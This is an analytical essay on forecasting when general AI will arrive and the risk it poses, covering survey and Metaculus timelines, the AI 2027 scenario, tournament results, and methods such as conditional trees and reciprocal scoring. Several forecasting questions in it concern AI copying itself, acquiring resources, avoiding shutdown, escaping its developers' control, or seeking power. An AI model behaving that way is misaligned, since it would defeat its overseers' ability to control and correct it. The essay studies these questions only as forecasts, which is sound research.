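| Survey of AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 (2016), 2060 (2022) | 2047 (2023) |
| Same survey | Fully automate labour | 2164 (2022) | 2116 (2023) |
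| LEAP experts | Outperform most professionals at non-physical work | None | 2050, if before 2100 (2026) |
| Metaculus | Pass the conversation, knowledge, coding and model-car tests | 2040 (October 2022), April 2033 (February 2026) | November 2030 (mid-2026) |
| Cotra | Match the Industrial Revolution in impact | 2050 (2020) | 2040 (2022) |
| Kokotajlo | Replace a company's software engineers | Late 2029 (January 2026) | Mid-2028 (April 2026) |
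| Lifland | Replace a company's software engineers | Early 2032 (January 2026) | Mid-2030 (April 2026) |
| AI Futures Project | Replace an AI company's researchers | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 (August 2026) | 2027 (November 2026) |

More recent models based on computing power give central estimates in the 2030s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organisation RAND.

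### How far the dates have moved

The researchers' forecast date for machines that can do every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. In the next round, which followed the release of ChatGPT, it was 13 years earlier. Their forecast date for full automation of labour was 48 years earlier in that round, but still in the next century.

Metaculus forecasters have moved their estimates of when general AI will arrive both earlier and later. Their median was 2040 in October 2022 and about mid-2030 some time after GPT-4o came out in 2024. By 26 February 2026 it had moved later, to April 2033, according to a copy of the page kept by the Longterm Wiki. By mid-2026 the forecast was November 2030, with its middle half running from March 2028 to October 2036.

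Metaculus also has an easier question about "weakly general" AI. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026, down from October 2042 about a year earlier. The question had not resolved by January 2026, and in mid-2026 the median was September 2027. A median date has only a 50% chance of being met, so one miss proves little, but it shows that large moves towards earlier dates can overshoot.

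The AI Futures Project is best known for a scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. These estimates are consistent. If 2027 had a 20% chance and every other year had less, 2027 would be the most likely year, even though AGI would probably arrive in a different year.

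The group's dates moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. When the scenario came out, Eli Lifland's median for a milestone slightly harder than the automated coder was 2030. By January 2026, Lifland didn't expect even the automated coder until early 2032, but by April that estimate was mid-2030.

The biggest change came in November 2026, after METR had spent three months inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

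They then kept only the model runs that matched the new estimate. In those runs, the median date for an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers was February 2027. The median was later when the runs also had to match an estimate for May. All the authors now think this milestone will probably come in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

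Learning from a surprise in this way is reasonable, but the new date depends heavily on one rough measurement. If Anthropic's progress is really only 1.3 times as fast as before, AI's share of the speed-up is a factor of about 1.2, and discarding so many of the model's slower runs was unnecessary.

### Was *AI 2027* on schedule?

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). For each measure they calculated a pace, where 100% means progress was exactly as fast as the scenario predicted. The overall pace was about 65%, rising to about 75% when they added more data in July. A later assessment by the same group gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them.

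The scenario predicted a score of 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. METR's time horizons grew at 104% of the predicted pace when measured against one curve and 66% when measured against another. The two figures differ because the graph published with the scenario contained an error.

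The scenario reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, at the end of 2027, about 32 months after publication. If every stage runs at a constant fraction $r$ of the predicted pace, reaching superintelligence takes $32/r$ months instead. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would arrive in mid-2029, and at 70% to 90%, between spring 2028 and early 2029. Being on course for a delay of three to 18 months is a good result so far for a forecast this detailed, published when many people thought its dates absurd.

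But the scenario's most important claims are about what happens once AI can do AI research, and the predictions for 2025 couldn't test those. The closest available measure is how much AI speeds up AI research, which is still partly guesswork, whereas revenue is easy to grade. In the February grading, the speed-up was about 17% of what the scenario had predicted. In November, Lifland and colleagues put it five months ahead of the scenario. Real progress may explain much of that reversal, but part of the earlier shortfall came from the group revising its estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025.

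### The disagreement in late 2026

Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason for the change. Patel argues that much AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is already good at, where persistence and combining known ideas bring results and a test shows whether an idea worked.

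Two weeks later, Patel hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Erdil put the chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Kokotajlo and Erdil differ mainly over whether AI that improves AI software could set off a long feedback loop without more computers or much new real-world data. Kokotajlo thinks that fully automated research would probably speed up progress a lot, and that AI's weaknesses, such as learning slowly from experience, would then disappear quickly. Erdil doesn't think the evidence so far supports much confidence in this.

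Other forecasts fall between these or define the question differently. In an interview, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year if nobody slows development (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026) puts the chance of AI replacing human AI researchers in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

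### Do the swings make the forecasts worthless?

Forecasts should change when evidence arrives, even though a forecaster whose date for AGI moves by years every few months can look as though they are making it up. Probability theory gives the amount of change to expect in the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI arriving by the end of 2030.

A rational forecaster's probability shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. Anyone who is sure that next month's evidence will move them from 10% to 20% already has enough reason to say 20% today. The average of the probabilities they might hold next month, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the one they hold now.

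This also fixes the expected amount of movement. Let $p_0$ be the first probability and $p_N$ the last, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Because nobody can predict the direction of a step from the earlier steps, the cross-terms average out to zero, which leaves

$$E\!\left[\sum_t (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\right]=E\!\left[(p_N-p_0)^2\right]=p_0(1-p_0)$$

If a forecast starts at 10%, its expected total squared movement is 0.09. Suppose a report will either rule the event out or raise its probability to 50%. For the average to stay at 10%, the chance of a rise must be one in five. The squared movement is 0.4² = 0.16 if the probability rises and 0.1² = 0.01 if it falls, which averages 0.04 given the chance of each. If it rises, the final answer then moves the forecast from 50% to either 0% or 100%, which adds 0.5² = 0.25. This happens one time in five, so it adds 0.05 on average and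 brings the total to 0.09.

A perfectly calibrated forecaster can go from 10% to 50% up to one time in five, so a jump of that size isn't a sign of incompetence. Going from 10% to 50%, back to 10% and up to 50% again is much more suspicious. The squared movements add up to 0.48, and a calibrated forecaster would do this at most about 2% of the time. Squared movements barely register steady drift. Rising from 10% to 50% in forty steps of one point adds only 0.004, so we can only detect the drift by noticing that every step went the same way.

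Published medians are dates rather than probabilities of a single event, and they can exaggerate changes of mind and disagreements. Someone might believe that AI will either automate its own research and reach AGI by 2030, or fail to and reach it in the 2050s. Raising the probability of the first outcome from 45% to 55% would move their median more than twenty years earlier, but the squared change in probability is only 0.01. Kokotajlo and Erdil's central dates are more than ten years apart, even though they said their probabilities before 2029 were not hugely different.

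The median date in a forecast can also move predictably without the forecaster having made a mistake. If someone thinks AGI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, their median date is always about six and a half years away, so it moves a year later for every year that passes without AGI. A survey's median can also change even if nobody changes their mind, because different researchers answer each round.

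We can roughly estimate how much the Metaculus forecast has moved by following the probability of one fixed event, general AI by mid-2030. That probability was about 50% when the median forecast was mid-2030, lower when the median was April 2033, and nearly 50% again in mid-2026. If it fell to 40%, the squared changes add up to about 0.02. Even if it fell to 30%, they add up to only about 0.08, while a forecaster who starts at 50% should expect a total of 0.25 by the time the question is settled. Swings of this size are compatible with sensible updating, but they don't show that the forecast is accurate, since an arbitrary forecast of 50% that never changed would have moved even less.

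There is better evidence that forecasts drift in a predictable direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly all had underestimated the pace of AI progress, with superforecasters and the public furthest behind. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took between six and 18 months. Mowshowitz similarly argues that people should have made many of November's revisions months earlier, based on what the companies were already reporting.

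If forecasters keep erring in the same direction, readers should correct for it, but they should be careful about applying a correction based on benchmark forecasts to AGI forecasts. The AGI dates forecast by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Metaculus all moved later after early 2025, so readers can't assume that such dates only get earlier.

### What could still make the dates wrong

A forecaster can respond correctly to every piece of news and still be badly wrong, for instance because the wording of the question skewed the answer. The RAND review found that asking about the same definition in different ways could shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. The review attributes the 69-year gap between the survey's two dates to the time needed for deployment. But employers seem unlikely to wait that long to adopt machines that do everything better and more cheaply, so the wording probably accounts for some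 of the gap.

Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also gave very different answers to different questions about advanced AI:

| What has to happen | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| One system passes a two-hour Turing test, answers expert questions, writes code and quickly learns an Atari game | 50% by 2060 |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 21% by 2050, 75% by 2100 |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or transforms the world as much as that would | 13% by 2070 |
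| World output in one year is more than 15% above its previous peak | 3.8% by 2070 |

Some of these are harder than others, so the answers should differ. About 30 superforecasters answered the first two questions, and 78 answered the last two, which were part of a follow-up survey that didn't reward accuracy. Even so, a journalist could have written a headline saying that superforecasters expected AGI by 2060, or that they thought it unlikely by 2070.

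Forecasters also rely on much of the same evidence, so their methods are less independent than they look. This weakens the RAND review's argument that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods. Hadshar quotes teams in the 2022 tournament that justified their answers by citing Cotra, Metaculus and the survey of AI researchers. METR's trend has had a similar influence since 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, judged the year's progress largely by how fast METR's time horizons were doubling. The AI Futures Project and Patel both relied on METR's report about Anthropic.

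Suppose each of $n$ methods has a typical error of $\sigma$, and any two methods' errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The typical error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

Averaging five forecasting methods would cut the error by 55% if their errors were independent, but by only 8% if the errors had a correlation of 0.8. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues list several simple extrapolations that all give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Most use Anthropic's own figures or METR's estimates of Anthropic's progress, so their agreement adds little confidence.

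Unknown bottlenecks could delay AGI even if every current trend is real. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that models will be superhuman at some kinds of engineering within a few years, but expects this to make experiments much easier without making the models fundamentally different, because good ideas will become the bottleneck. Effects on jobs could take longer still. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes self-improving AI seriously but argues that no lab milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

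Forecasters can allow for unknown problems by widening their range or choosing a later date, but they can't know how much to add. The model behind *AI 2027* gave December 2028 for its coding milestone, and Lifland chose 2030 to allow for whatever the model had missed. In the summer of 2026, Lifland still thought 2030 seemed more accurate. But the model had also missed things that would speed progress up, and by November Lifland expected a harder milestone in 2027.

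When AGI arrives also depends on policy and investment. The RAND review mostly assumes that investment and technical progress will continue, but notes that AI research has gone through long slumps before. The AI Futures Project hadn't previously made clear whether its dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but it now forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically possible. LEAP's question has no such condition, so its experts had to allow for regulation, recessions and wars.

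A forecast that assumes nobody intervenes can't be compared directly with one that allows for intervention. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by some year if nobody intervenes and a 20% chance if governments slow development, and that there is a 30% chance governments will slow it. The overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. One person could therefore report 60% and another 48% even if they agreed about everything. Forecasts may also affect policy, since Lifland and colleagues use theirs to argue for a pause.

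### Does a nearer date make AGI easier to forecast?

If AGI is two or three years away, forecasting it is a medium-term problem and should be easier, since forecasters can already watch the relevant systems being built. This assumes that the early dates are right. If Erdil's median is right, AGI is about 14 years away and forecasting it is still a long-term problem.

We can avoid the circularity by asking about a fixed date, such as whether AGI will exist by the end of 2028. The horizon is then two years, whoever is right. But this kind of question has become harder to answer as AGI has come to seem closer. In the 2000s, almost anyone could forecast confidently and correctly that there would be no AGI within two years. In 2022, superforecasters gave AGI a 1% chance by 2030. If a probability of 1% is correct, the expected Brier score is 0.01. It rises to 0.16 if Erdil's 20% is correct, and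 to 0.25 if the correct probability is 50%.

AI forecasters have made large errors over short horizons too. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That meant solving only five of the test's 15 problems, but the experts had expected it to take five years and it took a few weeks. Results also differed from the predictions of the AI Futures Project's model in less than three months.

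Definitions also matter more as the date gets closer. If AI replaces AI researchers a year before it replaces accountants, that gap matters much more to a forecast of AGI in 2027 than to one of AGI around 2060. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research credits Anthropic for making a prediction but wishes it were more precise and came with intermediate predictions, and thinks it is unlikely to come true. Without a clear test, people could still be arguing about whether the forecast was right after its deadline has passed.

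The main advantage of nearer dates is that forecasters will soon have results to learn from. Until now, nobody could check whether people who give AGI a 50% chance by some year are right half the time. Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts for the period before 2029 can be scored in a little over two years. If the AI they describe arrives before 2029, that result will have been about 2.5 times as likely under Kokotajlo's forecast as under Erdil's, taking Kokotajlo's probability as 50%. If it doesn't, that result will have been about 1.6 times as likely under Erdil's forecast as under Kokotajlo's. Either result should change some minds, but neither would be enough to show who is the better forecaster.

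## Does a good short-term record show whose long-term views to trust?

We will soon be able to score forecasts about AI before 2029, but few people who make a forecast about 2100 will live to see it scored. The usual hope is that people who are right about next year also tend to judge the end of the century better, so that governments can give their long-term forecasts more weight now. Tetlock and colleagues hoped to use short-term records this way for forecasts of nuclear war, but the two groups they compared gave nearly the same answers for 50 and 100 years ahead. The groups' forecasts about AI differ widely, so it matters whose we trust.

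Superforecasters' skill may not carry over to long-term questions, because they earned their title on questions that settled within months and often had plenty of precedents. They could look up a base rate and learn from each mistake. Human extinction has no precedents, and nobody gets feedback on a forecast for 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe existential risk as a field with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes", and argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments don't suit it.

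A good short-term record can also come from a tendency to expect little change. Someone with that tendency will do well on many questions about the next few months, and will also give a low chance of extinction. If this explains superforecasters' low estimates, their record supports those estimates only if expecting little change works as well over eighty years as it does over a few months.

### What the 2022 tournament found

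The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly tested whether short-term accuracy correlates with any particular view of long-term risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert in the tournament gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For the wider category of AI catastrophes, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The experts were also more worried than the superforecasters about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the gap was widest on AI.

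The two groups often agreed about the near future. Their median dates for an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad were 2030 and 2035, only five years apart, and both were too late.

Participants had four months to argue and were rewarded for sharing their best arguments, yet neither side changed the other's views much. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is no risk of an embarrassing result. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range, and overestimated how worried other people were. This fits their explanation, but someone who sincerely believed that AI would become dangerous only when it was much more capable would also make ordinary forecasts for 2025 and alarming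 ones for 2100.

After 38 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concludes that short-term accuracy has so far provided little evidence about whose long-term estimates are more credible.

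### Why the result is weak evidence either way

A score based on 38 questions is partly luck. *The forecasting proficiency test* says it takes on the order of 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from people who made some lucky guesses. Luck in the scores also hides any link between skill and views about risk. If the true correlation between them is $r$, the one researchers can expect to observe is

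$$r_{\text{observed}}=r\sqrt{R}$$

where $R$ is the reliability of the scores, meaning the correlation between people's scores on one set of questions and their scores on another set of the same size and kind. Suppose 100 questions give a reliability of 0.6. By the standard formula for shorter tests, 38 questions then give about 0.36. A true correlation of 0.25 would appear as only 0.15.

With 169 people, chance alone produces correlations as large as 0.15 about one time in twenty, so researchers would treat anything smaller as insignificant. With that cutoff, the test would miss a true correlation of 0.15 about half the time. The finding therefore can't rule out a modest link, in either direction, between skill and long-term views.

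The mix of questions is another problem, because expecting fast progress made people's forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. If the people who expected it also worried more about AI, their good and bad results would partly cancel out in a single score. The correlation between that score and risk estimates would then be near zero, even if accuracy on AI alone was related to those estimates.

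The groups also differed little in skill to begin with. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart.

On the AI questions, the experts gave the actual outcomes about 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did. A reader who started by trusting both groups equally would put the risk of extinction at 1.7%, halfway between their medians. If that reader counted only the AI questions and treated the results as a single surprise, they would trust the experts 2.5 times as much as the superforecasters and raise the estimate to 2.3%. Even this small change assumes that skill at predicting test scores is evidence of skill at predicting extinction, which is the point in dispute.

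### How near-term indicators change a long-term forecast

Researchers have tried to connect near and distant questions directly, by looking for events in the next few years that should change people's minds about 2100. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. A warning sign has a 30% chance of appearing by 2030 if the catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. If the sign appears, the new probability is

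$$\frac{0.2\times0.3}{0.2\times0.3+0.8\times0.2}\approx27\%$$

and if it doesn't appear, the new probability is

$$\frac{0.2\times0.7}{0.2\times0.7+0.8\times0.8}\approx18\%$$

The sign has a 22% chance of appearing, so the most likely result of waiting until 2030 is a drop from 20% to 18%.

The same sign would barely change the forecast of someone who starts at 0.12%. If they interpret it in the same way, they move to 0.18% if it appears and to 0.105% if it doesn't. Bayes' rule multiplies both people's odds by 1.5 if the sign appears. The second person would need about 13 independent signs of this strength, all pointing the same way, to get near 20%, and by then the first person would be almost certain of catastrophe.

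Two people who agree on what the evidence means therefore stay equally far apart in odds, whatever happens. An indicator is more useful for settling arguments if one side expects it and the other doesn't. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a nearly perfect indicator. Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and under 1% if it didn't. Their disagreement would almost vanish by 2030, because they disagree only about whether the growth will come.

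### The search for a question that would settle the argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for real indicators like this one. It brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 AI skeptics, who doubted the danger (unlike Tetlock's skeptics, who doubt long-range forecasting). Nine of the AI skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other specialists, several of whom had strong public records on short-term questions, so both groups included skilled forecasters.

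This kind of project is called an adversarial collaboration, because opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. The search went as follows:

1. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction, or a collapse so severe that the population or the world economy stays tiny for a million years.
2. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible indicators, most of which would be known by 2030. The pairs of opponents who discussed them on video calls also had to summarise each other's views.
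3. The organisers turned the most promising ideas into 33 questions. For each one, people spent about ten minutes estimating how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened.
4. The organisers worked out what each person must believe if the event doesn't happen. If $p$ is someone's overall risk estimate, $c$ the chance of the event and $p_1$ their estimate if it happens, then their estimate if it doesn't is

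$$p_0=\frac{p-c\,p_1}{1-c}$$

5. They ranked the questions by how much the answers would change each person's view, and by how much they would narrow the gap between each pair of opponents. Four questions got a longer look, of about an hour each.

The best indicator was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves without help, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It was the most promising question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of opponents. This is how it would affect the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom the study calls Blake and Yael:

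| | Blake, AI skeptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe, before the answer is known | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if testers find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If testers find these abilities, the disagreement grows, because Yael becomes much more worried and Blake's view hardly changes. It shrinks only if they find nothing. Combining the pair's views gives about a 22% chance that testers find the abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the gap will shrink by 1.22 points on average, or about 5%. They use a logarithmic measure of disagreement, whereas averaging the two possible gaps gives a reduction of about one point.

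Nearly all of that reduction comes from giving weight to Blake's view that the discovery is unlikely. If we use Yael's 31.5% probability of the discovery instead, Yael's two possible estimates average out to the original 22.9%. The average gap therefore stays at 22.7 points, so Yael doesn't expect to end up closer to Blake.

Over two months of work, the AI skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six people in the concerned group who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously, so even this small change wasn't all due to their opponents' arguments. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the remaining disagreement.

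One reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary goes further, arguing that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, so one that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records probably isn't good enough. This is a fair reason for caution, but the commenter assumes that those records carry over to a question like this one, and the tournament produced no evidence that they do.

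### Why the indicators were so weak

People who give a very low probability can't expect to change their minds much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1% or higher, because that alone would make the risk more than 0.1%. The study also covered only what could be learned between 2023 and 2030, the first seven of the 77 years before 2100. There may also be better questions, and the institute has invited readers to suggest them.

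The two sides also looked for different evidence. The concerned group would learn most from whether respected alignment researchers, who study how to make AI do what people intend, had halved their risk estimates by 2030. The median AI skeptic wouldn't change their estimate at all based on the answer. AI skeptics would learn most from whether superforecasters had become more worried. Each side trusted its own people, so the answer about alignment researchers would be more likely to widen the gap between them than to narrow it.

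On other questions, even people on the same side disagreed about what an answer would mean. Six of the concerned participants said that a year of more than 15% world economic growth by 2070 would lower their estimate of the risk, and five said it would raise it. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, and others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

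The 2023 forecasts also included a question on whether AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030. AI skeptics put the chance at 20%, and the concerned group put it at 10%. The skeptics' median risk estimate would be 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't, while the concerned group's would be 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't. AI's proofs in late 2026 may or may not meet the question's exact terms, but neither group had expected such results to resolve much of their disagreement.

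Much of the disagreement turned out to be about timing. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. They also estimated when AI might first cause a severe harm, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being:

| Period | Concerned | AI skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
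| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The figures are medians, so they don't add up to exactly 100%. Over a thousand years the two sides gave similar totals, about 40% and 30%. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the AI skeptics' was 2450. A quiet few years before 2030 would therefore fit the skeptics' view without ruling out the concerned group's.

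### Conditional trees

Forecasters in the 2023 project considered each indicator separately, although several could happen together and what one implied could depend on the others. A conditional tree addresses this by having forecasters consider events in sequence. They start with the question they care about, then choose an earlier event that would give them a lot of information about the answer. They estimate the chance of that event, suppose that it has happened, and choose the next event to consider. Then they do the same supposing that it hasn't happened. At the end of each branch, they estimate the chance of the final outcome.

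Here is a small tree with invented numbers. The first event, an AI escaping its developers' control in a test by 2028, has a 30% chance. The second, researchers finding a reliable way to prevent such escapes by 2030, has a 50% chance whether or not the first happens.

| AI escapes in a test? | Researchers find a remedy? | Chance of this branch | Risk of catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 15% | 10% |
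| Yes | No | 15% | 40% |
| No | Yes | 35% | 4% |
| No | No | 35% | 6% |

Multiplying each branch's chance by its risk and adding the results gives an overall risk of 11%. Someone who asked only about the remedy would find that it cuts the risk from about 16% to 6%, but the tree shows that nearly all of that benefit comes in the branch where an AI has escaped. In the other branch, a remedy lowers the risk by only two percentage points.

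A tree can also show where two people disagree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests putting your own probabilities into another person's tree and comparing the results with theirs. If they match until the last step, you disagree about that step.

The drawback is that the number of branches doubles with each yes-or-no event. Two events give four branches, four give 16 and ten give 1,024, and people have little evidence for most of the probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalists between May 2022 and October 2023. In a public version on Metaculus, people forecast whether AI will reduce the human population to below 5,000 before 2100. This version includes the four indicators that were most informative in the study, but it pairs each one separately with the final question and doesn't cover combinations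 of them.

Peter Scoblic and Tetlock have proposed a looser version for governments. As the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* explains, planners describe several possible futures, then write clusters of near-term questions whose answers would give early signs of which one is coming. Forecasters can be scored on those questions within a few years, but a good score shows only that they foresaw the signs. The link between the signs and that future remains a judgment that nobody can check until much later.

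### Scoring people on each other's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait. Organisers recruit people with good forecasting records and divide them into two groups that can't confer. Everyone forecasts the distant event and is scored on how close they come to the other group's median forecast. The organisers can score the forecasts and award prizes the same day.

The idea behind reciprocal scoring is that people who expect another group to look carefully for the truth can best predict that group's answer by doing the same. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Reciprocal Scoring* with questions that would soon have answers. In early June 2021, they asked 1,284 people to forecast Covid cases, the weather, share prices and oil prices on 30 June. They told one group that the most accurate forecasters would win $100. A second group could win the same prize by coming closest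 to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third group received prizes at random.

The results below are median errors, scaled so that the third group's average is zero. Lower is better.

| How people could win | Median error |
|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.34 |
| Accuracy | −0.53 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters' forecasts | −0.52 |

People who tried to match the superforecasters were about as accurate as people who tried to match reality. They did slightly worse on a second measure, which included how well they judged their own uncertainty. The 17 superforecasters scored −0.87, better than either group. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder. But the questions settled within four weeks, when the panel was likely to be close to the truth, so the experiment can't show that a panel's forecasts for 2100 are worth matching.

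Karger and colleagues recognise that the method could go wrong in several ways. One is that people might all settle on a lazy answer. If the question is how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and everyone expects the others to copy the first figure they find online, each person does best by copying it too. They propose including people known to work hard, so that the others have to work hard to match them.

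Someone might also ignore useful information that the other group lacks. The paper responds that large groups rarely miss much. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a particular article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if only one person finds it, that person would have to persuade enough teammates to move the median.

Conformity is the bigger danger for long-term questions. Suppose a forecaster's own best estimate is $t$, they expect the other group's median to be $m$, and they care about the truth with weight $\alpha$ and the prize with weight $\pi$. Their best answer is

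$$f=\frac{\alpha t+\pi m}{\alpha+\pi}$$

If a forecaster thinks the risk is 20%, expects the other group to say 2%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, they will answer 6.5%. A larger prize moves their answer closer to 2%. This conflict between the prize and the truth never arises in the paper's model, because everyone's information is unbiased and nobody has reason to expect others to differ from them. But on AI risk, people know that others disagree with them.

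The choice of panel can therefore decide the result. An answer of 0.4% for AI-caused extinction would earn an excellent score against the tournament's superforecasters and a poor one against its AI experts, while the reverse would be true of 3%. Organisers would have to decide whose long-term views to trust before they could use the method to find out. For the same reason, the tournament's finding that the most worried participants overestimated other people's forecasts is only weak evidence that they misjudged AI.

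### What the questions due in 2030 can add

Another set of the tournament's questions resolves in 2030, about eight years after people answered them. They cover the arrival of advanced AI, spending on computer research, employment, global temperature, renewable energy, epidemics and the use of nuclear weapons. These extra results will make the accuracy scores depend less on luck. They will also let the Forecasting Research Institute check whether people who forecast well over two or three years also do so over eight, and whether the best eight-year forecasters hold different views on extinction.

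The answers will be much more informative if something dramatic happens. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one. For METR's tests, the median AI skeptic gave a 1% chance that testers would find the dangerous abilities by the end of 2030, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. Finding them would favour the concerned group by 25 to one, while not finding them would favour the AI skeptics by about 1.3 to one.

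These ratios measure how well people foresaw the state of AI in 2030. The institute leaves open how much the ratios should change anyone's trust in the same people's forecasts for 2100. Someone could be right about how soon powerful AI arrives but wrong about whether it will want to harm people, or whether people will be able to stop it.

Questions about how AI behaves and how people respond relate more closely to that disagreement. One question from the 2023 project was whether, by 2030, developers will try to disable one of their own expensive AI systems because it has sought power. The concerned group's median forecast was 30%, and the AI skeptics' was 5%. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk would be 30% if this happens and 18% if it doesn't. The AI skeptics' would be 0.20% and 0.12%.

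## What should be done when the long term cannot be forecast well?

Governments have to make decisions about AI before anyone knows what will happen by 2030, let alone 2100. Some writers advise governments to ignore long-range probabilities and make society harder to damage. Others advise them to keep using the probabilities and try to improve them, or to plan for several possible futures and agree in advance what evidence should make them reconsider.

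### Preparing without probabilities

In a passage quoted by Farnam Street, the essayist and former options trader Nassim Taleb argues that it is much easier to tell whether something is fragile than to predict the event that will break it. Engineers can work out how strong an earthquake a building will survive without knowing when the next one will come. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) gives the example of the Netherlands, which designs its dykes for extreme sea levels, including some higher than any on record.

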